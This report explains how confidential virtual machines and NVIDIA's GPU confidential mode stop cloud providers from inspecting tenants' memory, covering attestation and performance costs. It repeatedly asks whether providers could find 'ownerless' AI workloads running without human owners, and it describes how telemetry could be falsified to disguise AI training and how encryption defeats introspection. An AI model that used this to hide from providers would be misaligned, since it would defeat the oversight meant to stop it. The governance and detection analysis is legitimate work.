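# Confidential Computing and Encrypted Virtual Machines as Limits on What Cloud Providers Can Inspect

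## What can a cloud provider see of an ordinary rented machine?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep a rented computer's memory encrypted while it is in use, so that the cloud provider cannot read what its customer runs on it. Firms with valuable data or AI models have good reason to want this. But anyone else who rents a machine can use the same protection, including some people the provider or the police would like to find and stop. How much the encryption helps these renters depends on what the provider could see without it and how often the provider looked.

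### Virtual machines and rented GPUs

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. A provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, owns data centres full of servers, and a tenant pays to use some of that hardware for anything from seconds to months. The tenant is usually a company or a person, but can also be software that operates an account.

Most tenants rent part of a server. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides the server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and its own share of processor, memory and storage. A virtual machine looks like a private computer to the tenant, but the hypervisor starts it, stops it and decides which physical memory it occupies. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the conventional design as a hierarchy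 of trust in which the hypervisor stores a virtual machine's state whenever the processor switches to other work and has full access to that machine's memory.

AI work mostly runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. A provider can attach GPUs to a virtual machine or rent out the whole server as "bare metal". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what providers could contribute to AI regulation, points out that a bare-metal tenant controls all the software while the provider keeps control of the network.

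Some cheaper GPU marketplaces offer a container instead, a packaged program with its own files that shares the underlying machine's operating system. Whoever administers that machine can generally read the container's files and processes without special tools. Testers for SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU rental firms, got a container when they rented from the marketplace Vast.ai. They complained that the site gave the hardware's location but did not name the firm behind it. On a platform like that, "the provider" is two parties, the marketplace that takes the payment and a host the tenant may be unable to identify.

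### Data at rest, in transit and in use

A tenant's data is at rest when it sits on a disk or in a backup, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use when it is in memory and the processor is working on it. Cloud providers systematically encrypt data in the first two states, according to *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, with keys tied to each tenant. A thief who walks out of a data centre with a disk therefore gets nothing readable. The encryption does much less to keep out the provider itself, which by default also runs the service that holds the keys. (Some tenants keep the keys where the provider cannot use them without consent, an arrangement known as customer-held keys.)

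Data is exposed while in use because an ordinary processor needs both the program and its data unencrypted in memory. For an AI system, that means the model's weights (its learned numbers), the text it is reading and writing, and any passwords or payment credentials it relies on. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that, as a general rule, a provider can read the memory of the virtual machines it operates without restriction. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

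### Ownerless AI workloads

An ownerless AI workload is an AI system running on computing capacity it obtained itself, with no person or organisation directing it or answering for it. A defender, such as a provider's security team or a government agency, would want to find one because it has no owner who could be ordered to switch it off or held liable for what it does. The provider whose machine it runs on may be the only party able to stop it, but first has to know which machine that is.

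Heim and colleagues focused on large AI developers, but they also considered a similar case: the enforcement tasks they propose for providers include disabling a "computer worm-like AI system". They rated cutting off a tenant's account as highly feasible, since providers already do so routinely. But in 2024 they judged it impossible for providers to cut off a particular model because of its behaviour without directly observing the tenant's code or data.

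### What providers record

Heim and colleagues tried to find out how much of that a provider observes in the normal course of business. They drew on public privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, and sorted the data into five kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a tenant falsify it? |
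|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP address, device identifiers | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Type and amount of hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, network traffic between servers | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
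| Node-level data | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | Some providers did | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level code and data | Program code, training data, model settings | No | Unclear; it would depend on how someone built the check |

A "node" is a single server and a "cluster" is a group of linked ones. The cluster and node readings are telemetry, meaning operating readings that do not include the content of the work. A tenant can falsify telemetry without editing the provider's power meter, by changing its own program until the readings look like those of a different kind of work. Heim and colleagues mention non-standard number formats and deliberately inefficient algorithms as ways to disguise AI training. They suggest that the computing time these tricks waste might be too expensive on a training run that costs tens of millions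 of dollars. The same tricks would waste far less money on a job that occupies one or two servers, so the deterrent is probably weaker there.

These answers are of limited help to anyone looking for a workload that has no owner. The entries that should name an owner are the easiest to fake. An AWS account, for instance, needs only a valid email address and a valid form of payment under the current AWS Customer Agreement. The entries that are hardest to fake give the size and duration of a rental but not its purpose. Researchers have had some success in inferring the kind of computation from telemetry (workload classification), but identifying a workload as training does not show whether anyone is in charge of it. Node-level readings are also incomplete. Heim and colleagues note that GPU utilisation is difficult to collect on bare-metal servers, where the provider has no software of its own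 on the machine.

In the last row of the table, Heim and colleagues write that providers typically cannot retain or inspect code and data, "by design". But in their text they describe conduct rather than ability, writing that providers *will not* access a tenant's data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them.

### What a provider is able to read

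A hypervisor can read a running virtual machine's memory to learn what the machine is doing, a technique called virtual machine introspection. Google Cloud sells this as a product called Virtual Machine Threat Detection. The scanner, which is part of Google's hypervisor, reads each enrolled machine's memory just after the machine starts and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine or running software inside it.

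Raw memory is only bytes, so the scanner first infers which operating system the machine runs and uses that to locate the kernel, the operating system's core. It compares the kernel's code with precomputed hashes (short fingerprints of data) to check for tampering. It also gathers a list of application names, the processor time each one uses and hashes of memory pages, and checks these against known cryptocurrency-mining software. At least once a day, the service also makes a short-lived clone of the machine's disk and searches it for known malware.

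Google uses this ability at scale, but its scanner has limits even on ordinary machines. It covers Linux far better than Windows and does not support machines with Arm-based processors. It looks for cryptocurrency miners, rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) and files with known malware signatures, so there is no particular reason to expect it to flag an AI system that runs a standard model on standard software. It cannot scan confidential virtual machines, or disks encrypted with keys that the tenant manages or supplies.

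Google built VM Threat Detection for tenants to use on their own machines. It began as an opt-in feature, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Google now switches it on automatically for organisations that enrol in the premium tier of its security service, though they can switch it off. The findings go to the tenant, and a tenant that wanted to hide its activity would not enrol.

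AWS is the major exception to ANSSI's general rule. Its servers use a design called Nitro, which AWS says gives no person or system any way to log in to the host, read a virtual machine's memory or read its encrypted disks. Maintenance staff have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which exposes a tenant's data. AWS acknowledges that its engineers sometimes cannot debug a subtle fault in place and have to reproduce it on separate hardware with the tenant's help, a drawback one might expect if the restriction is real. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the restriction also covers GPU machines and the data that tenants send to a GPU. AWS has also had the security firm NCC Group examine its claims, including that no employee can deploy code directly onto the hosts.

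Nitro still differs from confidential computing in the sense used here. It removes the tools for reading memory, but the tenant still has to trust the hypervisor, which AWS writes and updates. AWS could presumably build a version that reads memory. The company's own engineering and procedures prevent this, whereas a confidential virtual machine's memory would be encrypted with a key the hypervisor can't access.

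### What a provider may read

Contracts further limit the provider's access. In its Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS promises not to access or use a tenant's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises to tell the tenant about such an order unless doing so would be unlawful. AWS (2026) says the ban on operator access is both a commitment in its service terms and a feature of its hardware and software.

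The agreement gives AWS much more freedom to suspend or end a tenant's account than to inspect the tenant's machine. AWS can suspend an account as soon as it notifies the tenant, if it reasonably determines that the tenant's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party, or could be fraudulent. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can do either without having seen what the machine was doing.

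In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. Microsoft reviewed the matter with the law firm Covington & Burling and outside technical help. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, none of them opened the customer's content. They worked from Microsoft's own business data and found evidence in the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

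In this case, Microsoft reached a decision about a serious misuse from records of the kind in the upper rows of the table, and chose not to look inside despite having a strong reason to. But it started with a specific accusation from outside the company. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from Microsoft's president, Smith, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft also had a known customer to question and a commercial relationship to protect, neither of which it would have with an ownerless workload.

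Practice varies more among smaller GPU rental firms. Runpod's Community Cloud rents out machines that belong to third-party hosts. Runpod's terms prohibit those hosts from trying to access a client's data, but no technical barrier enforces the rule, and Runpod steers sensitive work towards its other tier, Secure Cloud. The published privacy statements are of little help, because Runpod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not cover information that the firm processes on behalf of business customers, and AWS's privacy notice also excludes the tenant's content.

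Unlike the large providers, the small firm GPUhub commits, in its terms for customised services, to actively monitor the content that such a service exposes to the outside world and to suspend the account if it finds anything illegal. It also reserves the right to report suspicious cases to the police. The exposed content is much less than what the service holds in memory, but the monitoring is routine, and it shows that the large providers' restraint is a business choice that other firms need not make.

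By the providers' own accounts, which tenants have little means of checking, routine inspection of tenants' machines was therefore already rare. On most ordinary machines, the provider could still look when it had a reason, such as a court order or a fault that threatened the service. Because there was little routine inspection, memory encryption mainly removes this ability to look when there is cause.

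## How does a confidential virtual machine shut out the host?

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) shuts out the provider by having the processor take over the hypervisor tasks that would expose the machine's contents, such as holding the encryption keys and controlling who can write to which part of memory. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the host is everything else on the provider's server, including the hypervisor.

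The two main designs for standard server processors are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. SEV-SNP followed two earlier AMD designs. SEV, from 2016, encrypted memory, and SEV-ES, from 2017, also encrypted the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. According to AMD (2020), both assumed a hypervisor that might have security holes but was not trying to attack its guests. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor that may be working with other software on the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists it as available in server processors from 2021.

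TDX also treats the hypervisor as hostile. Both designs therefore need a component on the server that the provider does not control. AMD uses its Secure Processor, a small separate processor that sits on the same chip and runs AMD's firmware. Intel uses the TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot access. The tenant has to trust these components, and both companies describe the protections as design goals rather than guarantees. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly found ways around these protections.

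Suppose that a tenant rents a CVM to run a language model and wants to keep the model's weights from the provider.

### Creating the key

On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor can read the memory even if the server encrypts all of it with a single key, which Intel (2026) calls Total Memory Encryption. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, which protects against someone who removes the chips. But the processor also decrypts the data for any software that reads it, including the hypervisor.

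Each CVM has its own key. On AMD's design, a hardware random number generator produces the key, and the processor keeps it in registers that software cannot directly read. On Intel's, the hypervisor calls the TDX Module to create the machine and selects an identifying number for the key. The processor then generates the key, and Intel (2025) specifies that the hypervisor never receives it. If the hypervisor tries to read memory using that number, the processor raises an error.

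### Loading and measuring the first software

The host also loads the first software a virtual machine runs. On an ordinary virtual machine, the host could add a program that copies the tenant's data, and the tenant would have no reliable way to detect it.

The host still loads a CVM's software, and nothing prevents it from loading the wrong software. But AMD's Secure Processor or Intel's TDX Module computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of what the host loads. Any change to the software produces a different hash. AMD's measurement covers the contents, address and type of each page of memory (a 4-kilobyte block), so rearranging the same code would also change the result. On TDX, the hypervisor has to finalise the measurement before the machine can run.

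This first software is unencrypted when the host loads it, so the provider can read it, and AMD warns tenants not to put secrets in it. According to Intel, the first pages typically hold the firmware that boots the machine and some working space, and most of the code and data arrive later. ANSSI points out that a tenant can start with a minimal program that fetches the rest from encrypted storage. The provider in the example could then read the boot code but not the model's weights.

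### Assigning and protecting memory

Encryption alone would leave the hypervisor many ways to interfere. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor maintains the tables that translate the machine's memory addresses into physical locations. It can overwrite a page, substitute a different one or point two addresses at the same page. It could do all of this to encrypted memory without being able to read it. In a replay attack, it saves a copy of an encrypted page and puts it back later, which might restore a permission that the tenant has since withdrawn.

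SEV-SNP is designed so that a virtual machine reading one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor checks the Reverse Map Table, which records each page's owner and the address where the page belongs. Only the owner can write to a page, so the hypervisor cannot overwrite it or replay an old copy.

The hypervisor can assign a new page of memory to the virtual machine, but the machine cannot use it until its own operating system marks it as valid. If the hypervisor later puts a different page at the same address, the new page lacks the mark and the next access triggers an exception. The operating system can then treat the exception as a sign of attack and shut down. This works only if the operating system never validates the same address twice, so part of the protection depends on the tenant's software.

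The TDX Module manages the address tables for each confidential machine's private memory and encrypts them with that machine's own key. The hypervisor can change these tables only through the module. The module also keeps a record of every physical page to prevent a page from belonging to two confidential machines or appearing at two private addresses. A page that the hypervisor adds after launch stays pending until the machine accepts it.

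The designs differ in what the hypervisor gets if it reads private memory. On SEV-SNP it gets the encrypted bytes. AMD acknowledges that the same data at the same location always encrypts to the same bytes, so an observer could tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Intel's processors keep a bit for each small block of memory that shows whether the block belongs to a TEE. If the hypervisor reads a TEE's block, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted bytes.

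AMD relies on its ownership table to stop software from tampering with memory. TDX's "logical integrity" mode uses the ownership bit, while its "cryptographic integrity" mode also stores a 28-bit code with each block of memory, computed from the encrypted data and a secret key. If the code does not match when the machine reads the block, the machine shuts down. Random tampering would get past the code about once in 268 million attempts. The codes take up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, so this mode makes the server somewhat less reliable. Only some processors offer it.

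Neither AMD nor Intel claims to stop every attack by someone with physical access to the server. AMD excludes attacks on the memory connections of a running server, and Intel's white paper on TDX excludes physical replay attacks.

### Running the machine

A processor switches between running a virtual machine and running the hypervisor. With an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read the registers at every switch, so it could pause the machine repeatedly and follow a calculation step by step. SEV-SNP encrypts the registers at each switch. The TDX Module saves their contents in memory encrypted with the virtual machine's key, then clears the registers before returning control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor receives the reason the machine stopped and any values the machine explicitly passes to it.

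A CVM still has to communicate with the outside world, so it marks some of its pages as shared, which lets the host read and write them. Data going to a disk or the network normally passes through these pages. Neither SEV-SNP nor the basic version of TDX encrypts that data, so the tenant's software has to encrypt it, for instance with full-disk encryption and a network protocol such as HTTPS. A GPU is also outside the processor's protected area and needs its own protection and attestation.

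In one deliberate exception, Intel's specification includes functions that let the hypervisor read and write the private memory of a machine created in debug mode. Since the hypervisor creates the machine, it could enable this mode without notifying the tenant. However, the attestation report includes the debug setting, so a tenant who checks the report would notice.

### Requesting a report and releasing secrets

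Without attestation, the tenant would have no evidence that any of these protections were in place. The host could run the software on an ordinary machine and claim it was a CVM. With attestation, the hardware signs the measurement, and a remote party can check the signed measurement before trusting the machine. The host cannot forge the signature because it depends on a secret held in the hardware, as *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* explains.

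On AMD's design, the exchange works like this:

1. The software inside the machine creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. It asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies a hash of its public key to include.
3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement and details of the system, then signs the report.
4. The tenant, or a service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
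5. If everything matches, the tenant encrypts its secrets so that only the holder of the private key can read them, and sends them to the machine.

In the example, the secret would be the key to the disk that holds the model's weights. The host carries the messages but cannot read the secrets. Including the public key ties the report to one machine. Without the key, the host could copy a genuine report from a CVM and present it on behalf of an ordinary machine that the host can read.

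AMD derives the signing key from a secret fixed in each chip and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. Older firmware therefore cannot produce a newer version's signature, which matters if AMD fixed a security hole between the two versions.

Intel's process has an extra stage. The TDX Module first obtains a report that can be checked only on the same server. The machine then sends this report through the hypervisor to the Quoting Enclave, an Intel program running in a separate TEE. The Quoting Enclave checks the report and signs it with a certified key, producing a "quote" that a remote party can check. The quote also includes version numbers for the components the tenant must trust. Intel's process adds another program to trust, but in both designs the chain of certificates leads back to the processor's manufacturer rather than to the provider.

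A valid signature alone does not justify releasing the secrets. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that Intel's certificates establish that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, but the customer has to judge whether its contents are acceptable. ANSSI likewise advises releasing secrets only to a machine whose hardware and software have both passed the check. If the host has loaded altered software, the machine can still run, but it should never receive the disk key.

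### Moving and stopping the machine

A hypervisor can copy an ordinary virtual machine's entire memory whenever it pauses the machine, moves it to another server or shuts it down, and it can keep the copy indefinitely.

A CVM's private memory leaves the server only in encrypted form. When the hypervisor moves a SEV-SNP page to disk, the Secure Processor records an authentication tag, which it uses to check that nobody has altered the page before letting it back into memory. Moving a TDX machine to another server requires a small helper CVM at each end. Each helper checks that the other server is trustworthy, the two exchange encryption keys, and the hypervisors carry the encrypted data between the servers.

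The hypervisor can shut down a CVM and take back its memory without the tenant's consent, but the private memory was encrypted with a key that the hypervisor never had. In the example, the tenant would still have the weights on its encrypted disk, but the provider would have no readable copy of the running model.

### What attestation proves

A valid report shows that it came from a genuine processor, that the protections were on, which firmware versions were in use, and what the measurement was at launch. If the report includes a public key, the tenant also knows it is communicating with that particular machine.

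The measurement does not cover everything the machine later runs. ANSSI notes that a machine can add memory pages after startup and that the report does not reflect their contents. A tenant can extend the check by having each program verify the next before starting it. TDX also provides registers where the machine can record measurements of software it loads later. But the software inside the machine has to do this verifying and recording, so the tenant can rely on the results only if it knows that the launch software does this properly.

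Many machines start with a general-purpose operating system that can download and run almost any program, so two machines could have identical launch measurements while one runs a payroll database and the other an AI agent. Even if the measurement covered the agent's program and model, it would not show what instructions the agent later received or what it did with them.

A measurement is also useful only to someone who knows which software it corresponds to. The tenant can calculate the expected value from its own copy of that software. A provider that sees an unfamiliar measurement could examine the boot software, which it loaded itself, but would learn nothing more from the measurement.

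Attestation does not establish who is renting the machine. AMD's report can include an identity block signed by the tenant, and Intel's has a field for the identity of the machine's owner. These can link a machine to a cryptographic key, but any person or program can create a key without giving a name. The basic report also does not show who physically controls the server. Intel has a separate scheme for that, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

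ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that no cloud provider's CVM service let a tenant verify the whole startup process. The provider typically supplies the first firmware and a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records how a computer starts up. Tenants often cannot inspect the code of either. Some of the provider's software may therefore be running inside a machine meant to keep the provider out, which is a serious gap if the tenant distrusts the provider.

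### Arm CCA and Amazon's Nitro

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is similar to TDX. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that CCA divides a system into four "worlds" and labels each page of memory with the world it belongs to. The hypervisor runs in the Normal world and CVMs run in the Realm world. The hardware checks the label on every access and blocks the hypervisor from Realm pages. A trusted program called the Realm Management Monitor handles the CVMs' address tables and saved registers, much as the TDX Module does on Intel processors.

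Qu and colleagues also point out that ordinary virtual machine introspection relies on a trusted hypervisor that can read the machine, so it fails on SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA. Their scanner runs inside the Realm Management Monitor, but it sends encrypted results to the machine's owner rather than the provider.

Amazon's Nitro, by contrast, still depends on a trusted hypervisor. AWS (2024) describes three main parts: separate Nitro Cards that handle storage, networking and overall control of the server; a security chip that protects the firmware; and a deliberately small hypervisor that keeps the virtual machines apart.

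AWS has recently gone further by isolating the part of the hypervisor that can reach tenants' data. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component. AWS has proved mathematically that it keeps machines' data private and unaltered, in 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). The proofs cover the functions that start, run and shut down a machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) work correctly. The component is available only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

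This is strong evidence about the code, probably stronger than most tenants have for any other hypervisor, but it does not show a tenant which code AWS has installed on a particular server. AWS introduced attestation for its virtual machines in 2025, but that relies on NitroTPM, which is also part of AWS's system. A tenant that wants a guarantee from a different company can choose an AWS machine with SEV-SNP. AWS encrypts the memory of all its machines on recent processors, but those with SEV-SNP are the only ones it describes as each having their own key.

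Tenants can also shut out their own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a machine image that the tenant's operators cannot access once it is running. Neither the provider nor the tenant could then log in to see what the software was doing.

### What the host can still do

SEV-SNP and TDX leave the provider in charge of its hardware. The table lists the main powers that the host keeps by design.

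| What the host can do | What the protections are meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Start the machine and choose its first software | Passing off altered launch software as the original |
| Decide when the machine runs and for how long | Reading its registers while it is paused |
| Stop the machine permanently | Recovering its private memory in readable form |
| Add memory or take it back | Reading private pages or secretly replacing them |
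| Carry, delay or block disk and network traffic | Nothing, unless the tenant's software encrypts the traffic |
| Move the machine to another server, if the tenant's policy allows it | Reading or altering private memory on the way |
| Interrupt the machine, for example when network data arrives | Faking certain internal errors (optional on SEV-SNP) |
| Limit the processor features it can use | Giving the machine false information about those features (optional on SEV-SNP) |

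The host can also observe some of the machine's behaviour from outside. AMD says SEV-SNP does not prevent "fingerprinting", in which the host uses memory access patterns or performance counters to work out what code a machine is running. AMD gave this lower priority because it considers a tenant's data usually more sensitive than the identity of its software. But the software's identity may be more useful than the data to a defender trying to find out what kind of program is running.

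None of these designs guarantees that the machine will keep running (availability), partly because encryption cannot make a server's owner supply processor time or electricity. Swidowski and colleagues note that the hypervisor can withhold the resources a TDX machine needs.

The provider also has good reasons to keep this control. A server has to remain usable when a tenant's software crashes, does not release the processor or tries to interfere with other machines. AMD therefore guarantees availability to the hypervisor but not to the tenant. The hypervisor can always regain control, for instance through a hardware timer, and can shut down any virtual machine without the tenant's consent. The host can also disrupt every CVM on a server at once. Intel's specification lets the hypervisor replace the TDX Module either while preserving the running CVMs or in a way that makes all their memory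 inaccessible. A tenant whose software has to stay online would therefore need a backup elsewhere, preferably with a different provider.

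## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and what does it cost?

A CVM protects only what stays in the main processor and its memory, but large AI models run on GPUs. An ordinary GPU must receive the weights and every prompt unencrypted, so the provider could read them on the way to the GPU or in the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, therefore built a confidential mode into its chips. It first appeared in the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and continues in Blackwell (including the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000) and the newer Rubin. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the mode as extending the trust boundary from the processor to the GPU. The mode depends on a CVM, so the server's main processor also has to support SEV-SNP or TDX.

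### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose a tenant runs a chatbot in a CVM with one GPU attached. The GPU starts in confidential mode and closes off part of its memory. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM and controls the GPU, then opens an encrypted session with it. The session is set up using SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices identify each other and agree on keys.

The tenant also needs evidence that the GPU is genuine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. The GPU signs a report on its own state, and an NVIDIA service compares this report and the CVM's measurements with known good values. (NVIDIA also supplies a verifier that tenants can run themselves.) If they match, the tenant releases the key to the model's weights.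 This normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual prompts.

A prompt then takes this route:

1. The prompt arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM. The software there decrypts it and splits it into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model works with.
2. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the tokens and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the host can also read.
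3. The GPU copies the encrypted tokens from the buffer, decrypts them and stores them in its protected memory.
4. The CVM sends the GPU its instructions over an encrypted command channel, which leads to a small control processor on the GPU.
5. The GPU works on the unencrypted data and produces the next token of the answer.
6. The GPU encrypts that token and returns it through a bounce buffer. The CVM decrypts it and sends instructions for the next one.

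The model's weights travel through the same kind of buffer when the tenant loads the model, then stay in the GPU's memory. As with disk and network traffic, the host can delay or block this data but cannot read it. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets the receiver detect any alteration.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Published accounts disagree about whether data stays encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says it does. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says the data is unencrypted and a firewall protects the memory.

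Hopper GPUs use a firewall to protect a section of their memory called the "compute protected region", blocking access from the main processor and from other GPUs. The GPU's copying circuits must encrypt data before writing it outside the region. Data inside the region is unencrypted, so the GPU can use its memory at full speed.

How Blackwell GPUs protect their memory is less clear, but the B200 and B300 more likely use a firewall than encryption. Asad and Grunseid's list of what the hardware encrypts includes copies between processor and GPU, commands, and the links between GPUs, but not GPU memory. However, they state that they did not audit any security property. Yin and Wang rely on the analysis by Gu and colleagues, which predates Blackwell support. They also found that a B300 in confidential mode did arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed and ran a memory-heavy test at 91%. These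 results fit a firewall but don't rule out encryption, since dedicated circuits can encrypt data with little delay.

NVIDIA's marketing document *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds to the confusion by describing workloads on both Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted", which is true of the CVM's memory but not of Hopper's GPU memory. The provider's software should be unable to read the data with either design, so the difference matters mainly against someone who can open up the hardware.

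### Links between GPUs

Many AI models are too large for one GPU. NVIDIA's larger servers connect eight GPUs through NVLink, a fast direct connection, and switches route data between them. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results, so a provider that could read this traffic would learn a lot about the computation.

Hopper offered two confidential computing modes. In the basic mode, each CVM gets one GPU, so there are no NVLink connections between GPUs to protect. In "Protected PCIe" mode, one CVM gets all eight GPUs and all four switches. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. The protection instead comes from giving all the GPUs and switches to a single tenant, and attestation covers both. A tenant that needs two GPUs therefore has to pay for eight or do without NVLink.

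Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Several confidential tenants can therefore share the switches. Yin and Wang found that an eight-GPU B300 server could be split into groups of one, two, four or eight, and that setting up a group took 10 to 20 seconds. They ran two confidential tenants side by side with two GPUs each, and each tenant could see only its own pair. A software bug stopped them from running calculations on all eight, but Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s. Commercial use had started by then, since BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* dates the cloud firm Corvex's production deployment to March 2026.

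The provider still controls how these shared links are set up. Its host runs the Fabric Manager, a program that configures the switches and decides which GPUs can exchange data. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can verify its CVM, its GPUs and the reported health of its links, but has no signed evidence of which Fabric Manager program is running, how it is configured or which routes it has given the switches.

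Link encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so this gap is probably less serious than an unencrypted link would be, though Yin and Wang didn't test an attack. But the gap leaves Blackwell tenants who share switches with weaker evidence about those switches than Hopper tenants who rent a whole server have. Yin and Wang suggest moving the Fabric Manager into its own protected machine, where tenants could attest it, and signing the switches' routes.

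### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. The delays come from moving data and commands between the CVM and the GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so the overall slowdown depends heavily on how often a program does these things. Published losses of output on Blackwell range from almost nothing to nearly 60%, the worst case that Yin and Wang measured.

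Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed tests. They used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off. The disks, model and GPUs stayed the same within each comparison. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so has an interest in reporting low overhead, but their report also includes some very poor results.

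They first measured the cost of a single "launch", a command that tells the GPU to run one small program. A launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, or about 12 microseconds more. They then wrote a test program that imitates the work of producing one token for each of eight simultaneous requests. Each step takes 181 launches, which gives an expected delay of:

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

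The measured step time rose from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, an increase of 3.7 milliseconds. The simple product explains only about 60% of that increase, although Asad and Grunseid present it as the whole mechanism. The added delay per launch would have to be about 20 microseconds to account for all of it. That is possible, since they call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured about 31 per launch on an eight-GPU setup, but they don't break down the remaining 1.5 milliseconds.

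Their next test gives better evidence that the number of commands matters. NVIDIA's software can record a series of launches as a "CUDA graph" and replay them with one command. With a graph, the step took 2.50 milliseconds normally and 2.59 in confidential mode, a difference of under 4%. The GPU was doing the same calculations as before, so nearly all of the earlier delay must have come from issuing commands one by one.

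Yin and Wang found a different bottleneck on a B300. They profiled vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, with 128 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode cut its output by 26%. Almost all of the lost time came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. Their tests ruled out launches as the cause. Asad and Grunseid blamed launches for a loss of about a third in vLLM, but they used a smaller model and eight simultaneous requests, so the two explanations could both be right.

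Serving software normally saves time by copying one token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. When Yin and Wang turned off this overlapping in vLLM, which takes one setting, output on the protected machine rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The unprotected machine produced 4,522 with overlapping on, so the change reduced the loss from 21% to 9%.

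### Measured costs

Asad and Grunseid got their best results with software that includes fixes for these delays. On one B200, the loss stayed under 1% as they varied the number of simultaneous requests. When they varied the length of the prompts and answers, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Without the fixes, the loss was 34 to 39% with a different model on one GPU. Because the models differ, the fixes may not account for the whole gap, but Asad and Grunseid also report that the fixes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

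With several GPUs, some overhead remains because the hardware has to encrypt the traffic between them. In tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when answers were 2,048 tokens long. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, which makes up a larger share of the work when answers are short.

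NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% in its own benchmark on B300s, which used a larger model and similar fixes. The article's headline claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance therefore describes its better results. Performance was much worse with Yin and Wang's default settings. In 2025, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, an academic group with no confidential-computing product to sell, measured losses of 4 to 8% on the older H100.

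| Measured by | Hardware and task | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, fixed software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, short answers | 14% |
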